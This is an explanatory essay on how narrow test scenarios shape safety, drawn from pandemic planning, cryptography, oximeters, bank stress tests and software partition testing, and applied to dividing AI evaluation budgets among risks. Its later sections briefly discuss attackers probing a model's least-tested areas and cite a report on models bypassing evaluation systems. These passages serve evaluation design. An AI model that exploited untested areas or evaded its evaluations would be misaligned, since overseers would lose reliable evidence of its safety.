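Ministers effectively abandoned the 2011 strategy when Covid-19 arrived, but some of the preparation for influenza was still useful. The government used a draft bill for an influenza pandemic as a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Researchers quickly restarted a dormant study of hospital patients designed for new infections. The country also had a stockpile of masks, gloves, aprons and other protective equipment. But the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in November 2020 that the stockpile had no gowns, although advisers had recommended buying them the year before.

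The parts specific to influenza were much less useful. Stocks of influenza antivirals did nothing against a coronavirus. England's specialist treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases had only eight beds in total. Specialists in these diseases already used testing, tracing and isolation routinely, and Hallett thinks the country could have been ready to expand these methods if planners had considered the two kinds of threat together. The Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy in lockdown and had to design one during the emergency.

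South Korea and Taiwan increased testing and isolated contacts much faster, using systems they had built or improved after their own outbreaks of MERS and SARS. Both countries had prepared partly for the last disease that hurt them, and the next one happened to be similar, so their speed is weaker evidence for broad preparation than is sometimes assumed. Their advantage might have been smaller against a disease that spread as fast as influenza. Still, a laboratory network can test for many infections, so money spent on testing is usually more useful against a new disease than money spent on a drug for one virus.

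Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team responsible for the risk assessments, defended the use of so few scenarios, telling the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything and that her team didn't have the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. The UK's approach was to use good risk assessment to identify the capabilities it needed, and to adapt them quickly. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, also thought that having a ready-made response to every possibility was unrealistic and that generic capabilities mattered more.

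Hallett's recommendations are compatible with both views. She wants planners to consider a range of scenarios for each kind of emergency and use them to identify the skills, equipment and laboratories the country would need in several of them. She also wants the government to reassess the whole strategy at least every three years. The 2011 strategy had gone more than eight years without an update.

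An AI developer can apply the same distinction to its safeguards. If a company has prepared mainly for a novice who wants to build a biological weapon, its ability to monitor use and withdraw a model quickly would also help against fraud, but a filter that recognises questions about pathogens would not. The company should therefore base any claim to be ready for misuse in general on which of its safeguards work outside biology, and it can only learn that by testing them there.

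### Cash machines, oximeters and banks

For about twenty years, academic cryptographers judged systems by whether anyone could break the mathematics. Banks' cash machines were among the largest users of cryptography, and in 1993 the computer scientist Ross Anderson surveyed how criminals stole from them. As Gaikwad recounts, almost all the fraud came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and weak human procedures rather than from breaking the codes. In one scheme, thieves watched customers type their PINs and then picked up discarded receipts, on which some banks printed the full account number.

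The work on mathematics was useful and was probably one reason thieves looked for easier methods. But banks kept quiet about fraud, so designers learned little about how their systems failed. Anderson's survey helped widen the field's idea of an attack. Researchers with other backgrounds later widened it further by showing that an attacker could work out a secret key by timing a calculation or causing errors in the hardware.

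Tests of pulse oximeters covered a narrow group of people. The devices clip onto a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood from the light that passes through. They give a continuous reading without a blood sample, which makes them very useful in hospitals. But manufacturers had calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and darker skin absorbs more of the light.

In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples. At a Michigan hospital, when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which looks fairly safe, the blood sample showed a dangerously low oxygen level in 11.7% of readings for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. Other researchers had documented the problem in 2005, but their work did not lead to a fix. The new study appeared during the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals were relying heavily on oximeters.

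Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2013 had asked for at least ten volunteers, and at least two of them or 15% of the group, whichever was larger, had to have dark skin. Two people are too few to show how often a device fails on dark skin. In January 2025 the FDA proposed testing at least 150 people. It had made a similar correction to drug trials in 1993, after sixteen years of keeping women who could become pregnant out of most early trials. That rule was meant to protect women, but it left doctors knowing less about how drugs affected women.

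American bank stress tests estimate whether a large bank would keep enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, during an imagined recession. The first round, in 2009, found that ten of the 19 banks tested needed a total of about $75 billion more capital, and it helped restore confidence during the financial crisis. In later years, the most severe scenario typically combined high unemployment with falling interest rates.

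Silicon Valley Bank had the opposite problem. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, and although the bank had since grown to about $200 billion in assets, its first test was not due until 2024. The 2022 test would probably not have exposed its main weakness, because short-term interest rates in that scenario stayed near zero, although one of the Federal Reserve's milder scenarios in 2015 had included a rapid increase. In 2024, after the bank failed, the Federal Reserve tried scenarios that combined rising rates with pressure on deposits, but the results didn't affect how much capital banks had to hold.

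### How a scenario becomes a design target

In most of these cases, people had a good reason to choose one event or group to test. They attached numbers to it, such as 2,200°F, 40 miles per hour or half the population. Designers and planners worked towards those numbers because a regulator, customer or minister would check them. Test performance improved, and people outside the process took the result as a measure of overall safety.

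A little algebra shows why the result becomes misleading. Let q be how well a design performs before anyone works on a particular test, and assume for simplicity that it would perform equally well in a related situation that nobody tests. Engineers then do work that raises the test score by e. If a fraction τ of that improvement carries over to the untested situation, then

tested score = q + e

untested score = q + τe

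The test score therefore overstates performance in the untested situation by (1 − τ)e. Suppose a car would score 60 on either side and needs 80 for a good rating on the driver's side, so the engineers add 20 points there. The passenger's side then reaches 78 if 90% of the improvement carries over, but only 62 if 10% does. The published score is 80 in both cases, so neither buyers nor the IIHS can tell the two cars apart without a crash test on the passenger's side.

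This also explains why a new test is often most informative when it first comes out. In 2012 manufacturers had not yet designed most of the 11 cars for the small overlap test, so e was close to zero and the results ranged from good to poor. As manufacturers worked towards the test, scores rose and it became harder to see which cars were strong in general. The effort was still worthwhile because it made the cars safer.

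GPT-5's mental health scores rose sharply soon after OpenAI began measuring them, which raises the same question. Only results on other kinds of conversation could show how much of that improvement carried over to them.

The mechanism fits the small overlap tests best, because the same car performed so differently on its two sides. It fits Three Mile Island only in part, since the equipment built for large breaks worked and the weakness was in how people used it. Silicon Valley Bank hadn't passed any test that could have misled its customers, so its failure had more to do with who was tested and which scenario regulators used.

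Gaikwad argues that in cryptography and medicine the correction came from outside the original community, not from sharper versions of the existing tests. The Three Mile Island commission offers some support for this. Kemeny remembered it as one of the most diverse groups he had ever worked with, and it identified a preoccupation that the nuclear industry had lived with for years. But the IIHS widened its own test after studying real crashes. An engineer at the company that made the Three Mile Island reactor had warned about operators cutting off emergency water, and British officials had asked about South Korea's quarantine four years before they needed one. Outsiders may be better at noticing what a test leaves out, but in several of these cases insiders had already noticed and couldn't get the test or the plan changed.

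## When does focused testing find more problems than broad testing?

Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether to aim tests at chosen parts of a program or pick inputs at random, and they have worked out much of the answer mathematically. In random testing, the tester draws inputs at random from everything the program might receive. In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into separate areas, such as one for each feature, and decides how many tests to run in each. For an AI model, an area might be a kind of risk, a language or a type of conversation, and a failure might be a single harmful answer.

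Let θ be the failure rate, the chance that a randomly chosen test fails. If the tests are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − θ)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)^n

If area i has its own failure rate θᵢ and the tester runs nᵢ tests there, the chance becomes

1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the areas.

### What the software studies found

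In simulations that Duran and Ntafos ran in 1984, partition testing was only slightly better than random testing, as Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) recount in *Proportional sampling strategy*, a review of the debate. The simulated programs had 25 or 50 areas, a few of which failed almost every time while the rest seldom failed. Duran and Ntafos ran one test in each area and compared the results with those of the same number of random tests. Most people had expected partition testing to do much better, because it uses what the tester knows about the program.

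In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) reran the simulation with many other settings and found that random testing was always at least 80% as effective. In one of the original cases, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over 25 areas. So if designing a targeted test costs over 28% more than drawing a random one, random testing finds more problems for the same money. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* applies similar reasoning even to an ideal systematic method. The more time that method spends on the analysis behind each test, the longer it takes to find a given number of errors.

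Hamlet and Taylor then changed one assumption, so that random tests seldom reached the areas with the most failures. Random testing fell to as little as 77% of the effectiveness of partition testing. From this and further simulations, they concluded that dividing the inputs helps only when it lets testers put more tests where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", or extra tests for code that failed before, changed late, came from the least experienced programmer or makes a designer uneasy. Under the last criterion, OpenAI would have tested GPT-4o further when its expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

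These results come from simulations with assumed failure rates, and Hamlet and Taylor acknowledged that validating their theory would require studies of real programs.

In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) used algebra instead of simulation to show that partition testing can be better than random testing, equally good or much worse, depending on whether the areas with many failures get enough tests. They also showed that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if all the areas are the same size and get the same number of tests.

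Areas of real software are rarely the same size, but Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, proved that the guarantee still holds if testers allocate tests in proportion to size. An area's size is the chance that a random test lands in it. If random tests come from real use, this chance equals the area's share of use.

The proof is short. Let pᵢ be the share of use in area i, so that proportional testing runs n·pᵢ tests there. The chance that every test passes is

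∏(1 − θᵢ)^(n·pᵢ) = [∏(1 − θᵢ)^pᵢ]^n

The expression in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the areas' pass rates. A single random test passes with probability Σpᵢ(1 − θᵢ) = 1 − θ, the weighted arithmetic mean of the same pass rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so proportional testing is never more likely than random testing to miss every failure. The two methods are equally likely to do so only if all the areas have the same failure rate.

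Chen and colleagues report a later proof that no other allocation has this guarantee. If an area gets less than its share of tests, all the failures might be in that area, and random testing would then be more likely to find one. When the shares aren't whole numbers of tests, Chen and colleagues suggest starting with one test in each area and giving each further test to the area with the fewest tests for its size.

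Proportional testing does no worse than random sampling, but it may do only slightly better. Chen and colleagues call it conservative and recommend it to testers who know nothing about where the failures are. They also report trials on published programs with planted faults, in which dividing the inputs into equal areas and running one test in each improved on random testing by an average of about 7.5%.

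Later assessments of partition testing were more favourable. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were incorrect. Gutjahr (1999) points out that the earlier comparisons favoured random testing by treating failure rates as known, although testers seldom know them in advance.

Suppose a program has ten areas, one of which gets nearly all the use, and we don't know which areas, if any, are broken. Each has an independent 1% chance of being completely broken. Ten tests drawn at random from actual use will almost all land in the busy area, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. Testing each area once raises that chance to 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%. But hardly anyone uses the other nine areas, so the extra failures may not matter much.

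### A hundred tests and one suspicion

Suppose a team has 100 tests for a chatbot and suspects that it answers medical questions badly. These questions make up 10% of use. If the suspicion is right, the chatbot fails on 5% of medical questions and 0.1% of all others. If it is wrong, the chatbot never fails on medical questions but fails on 2% of the others.

If the suspicion is right, testing only A finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99. Proportional testing, with 10 tests in A and 90 in B, finds one with probability 1 − 0.95^10 × 0.999^90 ≈ 0.45. If the suspicion is wrong, testing only A finds nothing, and proportional testing finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.98^90 ≈ 0.84.

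| Plan | Suspicion right | Suspicion wrong | Suspicion 61% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tests in A | 0.99 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 in A, 90 in B (proportional) | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 50 in A, 50 in B | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

If p is the chance that the suspicion is right, testing only A and proportional testing do equally well when 0.99p = 0.45p + 0.84(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.61. At that point an even split is much better than either, and the best possible split, 46 tests in A and 54 in B, is only about a tenth of a percentage point better than the even split. The even split beats proportional testing when p is above about 0.3, and it beats testing only A unless p is above about 0.9, so a team doesn't need a precise estimate of p to choose a good plan.

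The even split does well because of diminishing returns. A test helps find a first failure only if all the earlier tests passed, so the nth test in A adds θ(1 − θ)^(n−1) to the chance of finding one. At a 5% failure rate, the first test adds 5 percentage points, the 50th adds 0.4 and the 100th adds 0.03. Moving the second fifty tests from A to B therefore lowers the chance of finding a failure by about 7 points if the suspicion is right and raises it by 64 if it is wrong. The team would have to be about 98.5% sure of its suspicion to justify putting even the last of its 100 tests in A.

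A team that can run only a few tests can have good reason to focus on one suspicion, even when a team with the same suspicion and many more tests should not. If the team had only ten tests and was 61% sure of its suspicion about A, testing only A would find a failure with probability 0.24, compared with 0.18 for an even split and 0.10 for proportional testing. Each of the ten tests would be more likely to reveal the first failure if it were run in A rather than B. At these failure rates, a team that is 61% sure should test only A if it has up to about 27 tests, and start to spread them if it has more.

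If the suspicion is right, tests in A take an average of 20 attempts to find the first failure, while random tests across the whole chatbot take about 170. It may therefore be worth using a few early tests to check the suspicion.

### Finding one failure and finding many problems

All these figures measure the chance of finding at least one failure. *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and Tse, 1997) shows that testers can raise that chance by moving tests towards areas with higher failure rates, and that they need to know only how the areas rank by failure rate. The extreme version of this approach puts every test in the worst area. Chan and colleagues advise against that because it would never reveal faults anywhere else.

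Suppose the chatbot's failure rate is 5% in area A and 2% in area B. Testing only A is slightly more likely than the even split to find at least one failure, with a probability of 0.99 compared with 0.97, but it can find a problem in only one area. The even split finds the problem in A with probability 0.92 and the problem in B with probability 0.64, so it finds problems in 1.56 areas on average. A safety team usually wants to find as many serious problems as it can, so the chance of finding at least one failure overstates the value of focused testing.

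### When failures differ in severity

The formulas also count all failures equally, whether the system writes a clumsy sentence or recommends a fatal dose. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, judge testing methods by how reliable the software is after developers fix what the tests found. By that measure, the method that finds the most failures can be the worse choice. If targeted tests find twenty faults that almost never occur in use, and random tests find one that affects one user in a hundred, the random tests have probably improved reliability more.

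Their analysis counts how often a fault causes a failure but not how much harm each failure does. Chen and colleagues describe a 1993 result by Tsoukalas and others that includes both. If the tests find no failures, the team gets the best assurance about the total harm from any that remain by allocating tests in proportion to each area's share of use multiplied by the harm a failure there would do. For the chatbot, if a bad medical answer does nine times as much harm as any other failure, the team should run 50 of its 100 tests in each area (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If it does 100 times as much, about 92 of the tests should go to medical questions.

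Frankl and colleagues note that a team may prefer a reliable modest gain to a small chance of a large one. At the 61% break-even point, testing only A and proportional testing have the same average chance of success. But testing only A has no chance if the suspicion is wrong, while proportional testing has a chance of at least 0.45 whether or not the suspicion is right. A cautious team could reasonably prefer proportional testing if those were its only options.

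### When tests resemble one another

If a chatbot answers a question about paracetamol safely, it will probably answer a reworded version safely too. Testers therefore learn much less from fifty rewordings of one question than from fifty independent tests. As a result, returns within an area diminish faster than the formula suggests, which strengthens the case for spreading tests across areas and within each one.

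Some software testers make direct use of the way failures cluster. In adaptive random testing, a program generates several random inputs and runs the one least like those that have already passed. Chen and colleagues report a study of 12 programs in which this method found the first failure with far fewer tests in nine of them, up to 50% fewer. The reduction was only slight in the other three because their failures were isolated points, not clusters.

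Spacing tests more evenly helps when testers have no idea where to look, but a well-founded suspicion about where the failures are can help much more. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing* that a tester who knows the size and shape of the failing region, but not its location, can at best halve the number of tests that random testing needs. For example, if the region covers 1% of the inputs, random testing needs about 100 tests on average to hit it. A perfect grid would have about 100 points, one of which must hit the region, and the tester would reach that point after about 50 tests on average. In the chatbot example, knowing the location cut the number of tests by a factor of more than eight.

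### When a deep test has a minimum cost

So far, the first test in an area has always been the most valuable, but a deep test may find nothing until the team has built the right tools, recruited specialists and learned how to bring out the model's ability. GPT-4 Turbo scored much higher on hacking with better scaffolding, which shows how much a test can miss before that point. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's full ability, so a team may not know whether it has invested enough.

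Suppose a dangerous ability is in exactly one of two areas, each equally likely. Preparing to test each area takes 40 days, and each day of testing after that has a 5% chance of revealing the ability if it is there. The table shows the team's chance of finding it.

| Budget | All on one area | Half on each area |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.32 | 0 |
| 100 days | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 200 days | 0.50 | 0.95 |

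If the team splits 60 days between the two areas, it finds nothing, because it never finishes preparing for either test. With 200 days, splitting is better than staying with one area, where the team would almost certainly find the ability if it were there but has only a 50% chance of having chosen correctly. The two plans are equally likely to succeed at about 106 days.

The strongest mathematical argument for concentrating on a few catastrophic risks is that laboratory trials and realistic hacking tests need a lot of preparation. This is a poor argument for leaving out tests that need little. A set of questions in another language may take only a day or two to prepare, so a team can add it without giving up a deep test. Preparation for one area can also reduce the preparation needed for another, for example when tools built for hacking tests also work for tests of how agents behave.

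### When someone is looking for the weak area

Testing each use in proportion to how common it is makes sense if harm comes from ordinary users who run into failures by accident, but attackers will look for the model's weakest points. Barnett and Thiergart argue that ruling out misuse requires testers to find every route an attacker could exploit, which is much harder than estimating an average failure rate.

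Suppose the chatbot has one weakness, in either area, that can be exploited on 5% of attempts. Proportional testing has a 99% chance of finding it if it is in B but only a 40% chance if it is in A, because A gets ten tests. If it is in A, an attacker who tries 60 times there has a 95% chance of success, however few ordinary users ask about medicine. Fifty tests in each area would have a 92% chance of finding the weakness wherever it was. If a weakness would be equally harmful in either area, a team worried about attackers should therefore pay little attention to each area's share of use.

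Testing only the suspected area is risky for the same reason. If attackers know that a developer tests thoroughly for help with pathogens but barely for help with fraud, they have a good reason to try fraud. Tests of accidental failures don't have this problem, because users' mistakes don't depend on what the developer tested.

### What 300 passes show

Hamlet and Taylor distinguish between testing to find failures and testing to build confidence. Testers looking for failures should try strange and difficult inputs, while those estimating how often a program will fail in ordinary use need inputs that resemble that use. Once developers have fixed the faults that targeted tests exposed, passing those tests again is weak evidence about the rest of the program.

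The rule of three is a shortcut for the margin of error that remains when every test in a random sample passes. Setting the chance of n passes in a row, (1 − θ)^n, equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 passes, the 95% upper bound is about 3/300, or 1%. If the 300 tests are really 30 questions with ten rewordings each, and the rewordings always give the same result, the bound is nearly 10%.

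The rule also shows why random sampling can't deal with rare catastrophes. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million requires about 4.6 million tests without a failure. One passed test in each of 100 areas supports high confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 25. They conclude that testers must look for catastrophic failures deliberately. If a model gives dangerous help in 1% of conversations about a laboratory technique, and one conversation in 10,000 is about that technique, the overall rate is one in a million. Three hundred tests on the technique would have a 95% chance of finding the problem, while 300 random conversations would almost certainly miss it.

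The 1% bound applies only to the kind of input the testers sampled. If all 300 tests were medical questions, the chatbot could still fail on every non-medical question, which would be 90% of its use. A random sample of all conversations would bound the overall failure rate but could still miss rare subjects. A subject that comes up once in 1,000 conversations has a 74% chance of not appearing in the sample (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74).

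In the formula for partition testing, an untested area has nᵢ = 0 and contributes a factor of (1 − θᵢ)^0 = 1, whether it fails once in a million times or nine times in ten. Testers therefore can't use passes in other areas to tell these two cases apart unless they have separate evidence that the areas are related.

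## How should limited testing resources be divided among risks?

An organisation planning an evaluation portfolio faces a harder problem than a team dividing 100 tests between two parts of a chatbot. It has no agreed list of areas to test, and the possible failures range in severity from a rude answer to an epidemic. Governments, universities and specialist firms may also already be testing for some of the same risks.

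### A selection procedure

The procedure below combines advice from several sources. Steps 3, 5 and 6 are suggestions, not established practice.

1. List possible risks from several kinds of source. The EU's Code of Practice sets out a process for this.
2. For each risk, write a pathway from the model to the harm. The Code asks for this too, and so do Gekker and colleagues.
3. Estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain those estimates are, what a test would cost, and how well other evaluators already cover the risk.
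4. Ask which decision a test result could change. Gekker and colleagues start here.
5. Give each risk a screening test, a deep test or no test.
6. Decide in advance what would move a risk up or down a level.
7. Publish the risks left out, with reasons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends this for individual benchmarks, and the same reasoning applies to a portfolio.

Companies that sign the EU Code begin with five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They list specific risks of each type, drawing on general research, what they know about the model and similar ones (including accidents and near misses), and information from the EU's AI Office and independent experts. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic (roughly, those that come from the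 most capable models and could do large-scale damage). The four risks that the Code names stay on the list whatever the result. The companies then write scenarios for every risk they have identified. Much of this depends on each company's own judgement, so two companies could follow the process honestly and end up with different lists.

Suppose a company is about to let its assistant make phone calls. It lists fraud as a risk because banks have reported scams that use cloned voices. In the pathway to harm, one criminal runs hundreds of calls at once, and in each the assistant pretends to be a relative in trouble. Gekker and colleagues advise testers to look for the capability that would make a critical difference, usually because it removes a bottleneck, does the hardest part of the work or lets an attacker operate on a much larger scale. Here the difference is scale, because a con artist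 already knows what to say but can make only one call at a time. The test should therefore measure how many calls the assistant can carry on without supervision.

The company could respond to a bad result by limiting simultaneous calls, so the test could change a decision. If it had already decided on a strict limit, the test would be of little use for that decision. Gekker and colleagues start with the decision because this saves so much work. For example, an official responsible for one country over the next year doesn't need a scenario about nuclear plants if the country has none. For a whole portfolio, listing the risks first is probably easier, because a company may not know what it would do about a harm until somebody has described it.

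Scores in step 3 should be rough quantities, such as deaths or dollars to the nearest factor of ten. Many organisations rate severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them, but then a very unlikely epidemic (5 × 1) ties with a very common spelling mistake (1 × 5). Severity scales in benchmarks have the same weakness, because it is often unclear whether each step means a similar increase in harm.

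Other evaluators' work on a risk should lower its priority only if they tested the same model recently and published enough detail to judge the result. Even then, some duplication is useful. Gekker and colleagues want evaluations to overlap because a capable model can fail a single test for an accidental reason, and a weak model can pass one by luck.

If the team with 100 tester-days ran a five-day screening test on each of its ten risks, it would have 50 days left, too few for a 55-day deep test. If the team finds that no result could change what the company does about two of the risks, it can skip those two screening tests. That leaves 60 days, enough for one deep test of whichever risk looks worst after screening.

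Triggers should be specific enough that nobody has to argue later about whether they have been met. The company might promise a deep test of fraud if more than two of 50 simulated victims agree to pay, if police link a scam to its product, or if a new version can hold much longer conversations. It might lower fraud's priority after two releases with good results and no relevant change. The UK's AI Security Institute lacked a trigger like this when it left the internet open to more capable agents in 2026.

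### When a test is worth running

Decision analysts measure the value of information by how much it improves the outcome of a decision, on average. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause harm costing 1,000. Safeguards cost 30 and prevent the harm completely. A test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models (a sensitivity of 0.8) and passes 95% of harmless ones (a specificity of 0.95).

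Without a test, the developer should add safeguards if the chance of danger is above 3%, because 0.03 × 1,000 = 30.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Average cost without a test | Average cost with a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No safeguards | 20 | 5.95 | 14.05 |
| 5% | Safeguards | 30 | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| 60% | Safeguards | 30 | 30 | 0 |

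In the 2% case, the test raises a correct alarm in 1.6% of cases and a false alarm in 4.9%, for a total of 6.5%. Adding safeguards after every alarm brings an average loss of 0.065 × 30 = 1.95. The test misses a dangerous model in another 0.4% of cases, which adds an average loss of 4. The total is 5.95, compared with 20 if the developer releases the model untested.

At 5%, the developer would have added safeguards even without the test, so the benefit comes from leaving them off after a pass. This saves money but leaves a 1% chance of a disaster that safeguards would have prevented. In the calculation, the savings outweigh that risk, but someone could reasonably disagree if they think the harm is irreversible or would fall on people other than those who save the money.

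If the chance of danger is 60%, the test has no value, because the chance is still 24% after a pass and the developer needs safeguards whatever the result. With these numbers, the test has value only if the chance of danger is between about 0.2% and 13%, and it is most valuable at 3%, where the developer has no clear preference between the two choices. Uncertainty matters in step 3 because a test helps most when the decision could easily go either way. The most alarming risk may not need a test if everyone already agrees on the response, although a test might still show which safeguards work.

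The same arithmetic can help a developer choose between screening and deep tests. Suppose the test above is a screening test costing 1, and a deep test with a sensitivity of 0.99 costs 6. At 2%, the screening test is the better choice, with a net benefit of 13.1 compared with 11.7 for the deep test. At 5%, the deep test is better, with 20.6 compared with 16.4. At 60%, the deep test is worth 5.6, slightly less than it costs, so the developer should run neither test and spend the money on something else.

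### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Companies can estimate part of a risk's likelihood from what people actually ask. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that fall into that category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The review applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, using prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations.

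| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

These figures follow the review's appendix. The review's main table lists the larger result under violence, apparently because the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content were swapped. Even with that table's refusal rates, the formula would give about 1,500 failures per million for violence and 9,000 for sexual content, so sexual content is the more common problem with either set of rates.

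The refusal rates for these two categories are only four percentage points apart, but the estimated failures differ by a factor of almost ten. A company that looked only at refusal rates could have given both the same priority. The estimates are rough because WildChat's users are not typical of all users, and real requests in a category may be milder than benchmark requests. A model may also answer a request it should have refused without causing harm.

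Prevalence can also change a risk's priority from one company to another. The review tested chatbots on conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave answers rated below "good" 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the review assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of these users and Claude 3%. The researchers stress that the estimate is a guide to priorities, not a count of people harmed.

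Ranking risks by prevalence alone would put rare catastrophes last. If one request in ten million seeks serious help with a pathogen, a sample the size of WildChat has about a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the formula gives the risk a weight of zero, whatever the model's failure rate. The formula also ignores how severe each failure is and how attackers' requests may change once they learn that a new model can help them.

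The review therefore includes severity in a second calculation, which estimates the cost of copyright claims. It combines GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate with rough figures for how often people request copyrighted material, how often an infringement leads to a legal claim and how much courts award. For a service with 3.6 million requests a year, the expected annual cost is roughly $10,000.

That figure is probably too low because the review uses an award of $31,591, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Awards are extremely uneven, with most between $345 and $2.9 million. If they follow a log-normal distribution, the average award is about $400,000, and the expected cost is about 13 times higher. A few enormous cases account for most of the average, so a company that plans around a typical case will underestimate its expected losses, a problem that matters even more for catastrophes.

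### Invented numbers and disputed values

A fair criticism of these calculations is that nobody knows the numbers in them. In the 2% case above, if the true harm is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the developer should add safeguards even after a pass. If it is 100, safeguards aren't worth adding even after an alarm. An error of a factor of ten in either direction therefore makes the test worthless, because its result wouldn't change the decision. Estimates of catastrophic harm are often uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

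The review cites Roel Dobbe's objection that this style of reasoning may not suit AI, because failures come from complex interactions between people, institutions and machines rather than from parts that break at random. But according to the review, nuclear and aviation engineers face the same difficulty. They treat their estimates as approximate, use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk, and then add safety margins.

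It seems best for a team to run the calculation with a low, a middle and a high estimate. If a risk gets a deep test in all three cases, the exact figure doesn't matter. If the answer changes, the team knows which estimate to improve. It can also publish its assumptions for others to challenge. A team that refuses to write numbers down still has to divide its budget, and its choices will imply estimates that nobody can check.

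Better data won't settle disagreements about values. The review describes a study in which male participants rated the same chatbot answers as less toxic than female participants did. Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers than liberal and white participants did. A majority vote would hide these differences, possibly at the expense of the people most exposed to the harm. A company can instead score a risk separately for each group and see whether the risk's priority changes. The company still has to judge for itself whether damage to an election counts as severe.

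So it matters who chooses the list. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to. One of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A developer knows its own systems best, so it should contribute to the list. But if it also has the final say, outside assessors may end up testing only what the developer chose.

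### Dividing the work

*FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes first-party evaluation, which a company does itself; second-party evaluation, which it hires others to do; and third-party evaluation, which independent researchers do. People often call all outside testing "third-party", which can hide that the company being tested is paying for it.

Each kind of evaluator has different advantages. Developers can test unfinished models and see the training data. Government institutes can work with classified information. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of AI safety. Specialists can build a labour-intensive test once and use it on many companies' models. If a deep test takes 40 days to prepare, five developers working separately will need 200 days in total, while one specialist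 will need 40. But any mistakes the specialist makes will affect all five results.

Outside testing can confirm what a developer has already found or examine risks that it hasn't tested. Confirmation makes existing results more trustworthy but doesn't address risks the developer never examined. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, focuses mostly on confirming a company's safety claims, though it also mentions independent methods and extra expertise. *FLARE-AI* puts more emphasis on coverage, because a company's staff have only some of the relevant experience and viewpoints.

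#### Money and shared blind spots

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers ran 68% of them themselves. Different developers often use the same few outside evaluators. These evaluators get their funding from a small group of charities, companies and governments, and some receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose.

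Funding can affect which risks evaluators study, even if nobody interferes with the results. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that evaluators feel pressure to look for frightening model capabilities because such discoveries attract attention from the press and from company founders. This is an opinion piece, but its argument fits the lack of outside research on subjects such as the working conditions of data labellers. Leicht suggests that evaluators become ordinary service firms, with governments and civil society deciding what they test.

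An evaluator can also pay for its own work. The start-up Gray Swan says it independently funds a public tracker of 17 indicators and controls its conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The indicators include manipulative design and ideological bias, which most frontier safety frameworks leave out. Gray Swan has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models the tracker rates. The relationship is worth knowing about, although these results show no sign of favouritism, since some Nvidia models did very badly.

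Evaluators with the same funders, training and benchmarks may also make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer and an outside evaluator each miss 20% of serious faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of those faults will be missed by both. But if 15% are of a kind that neither thinks to look for, slightly more than 15% will be missed by both, and the outside evaluator will have added very little. A university that runs a modest test for an unusual risk may therefore find more new problems than another specialist who repeats the standard tests.

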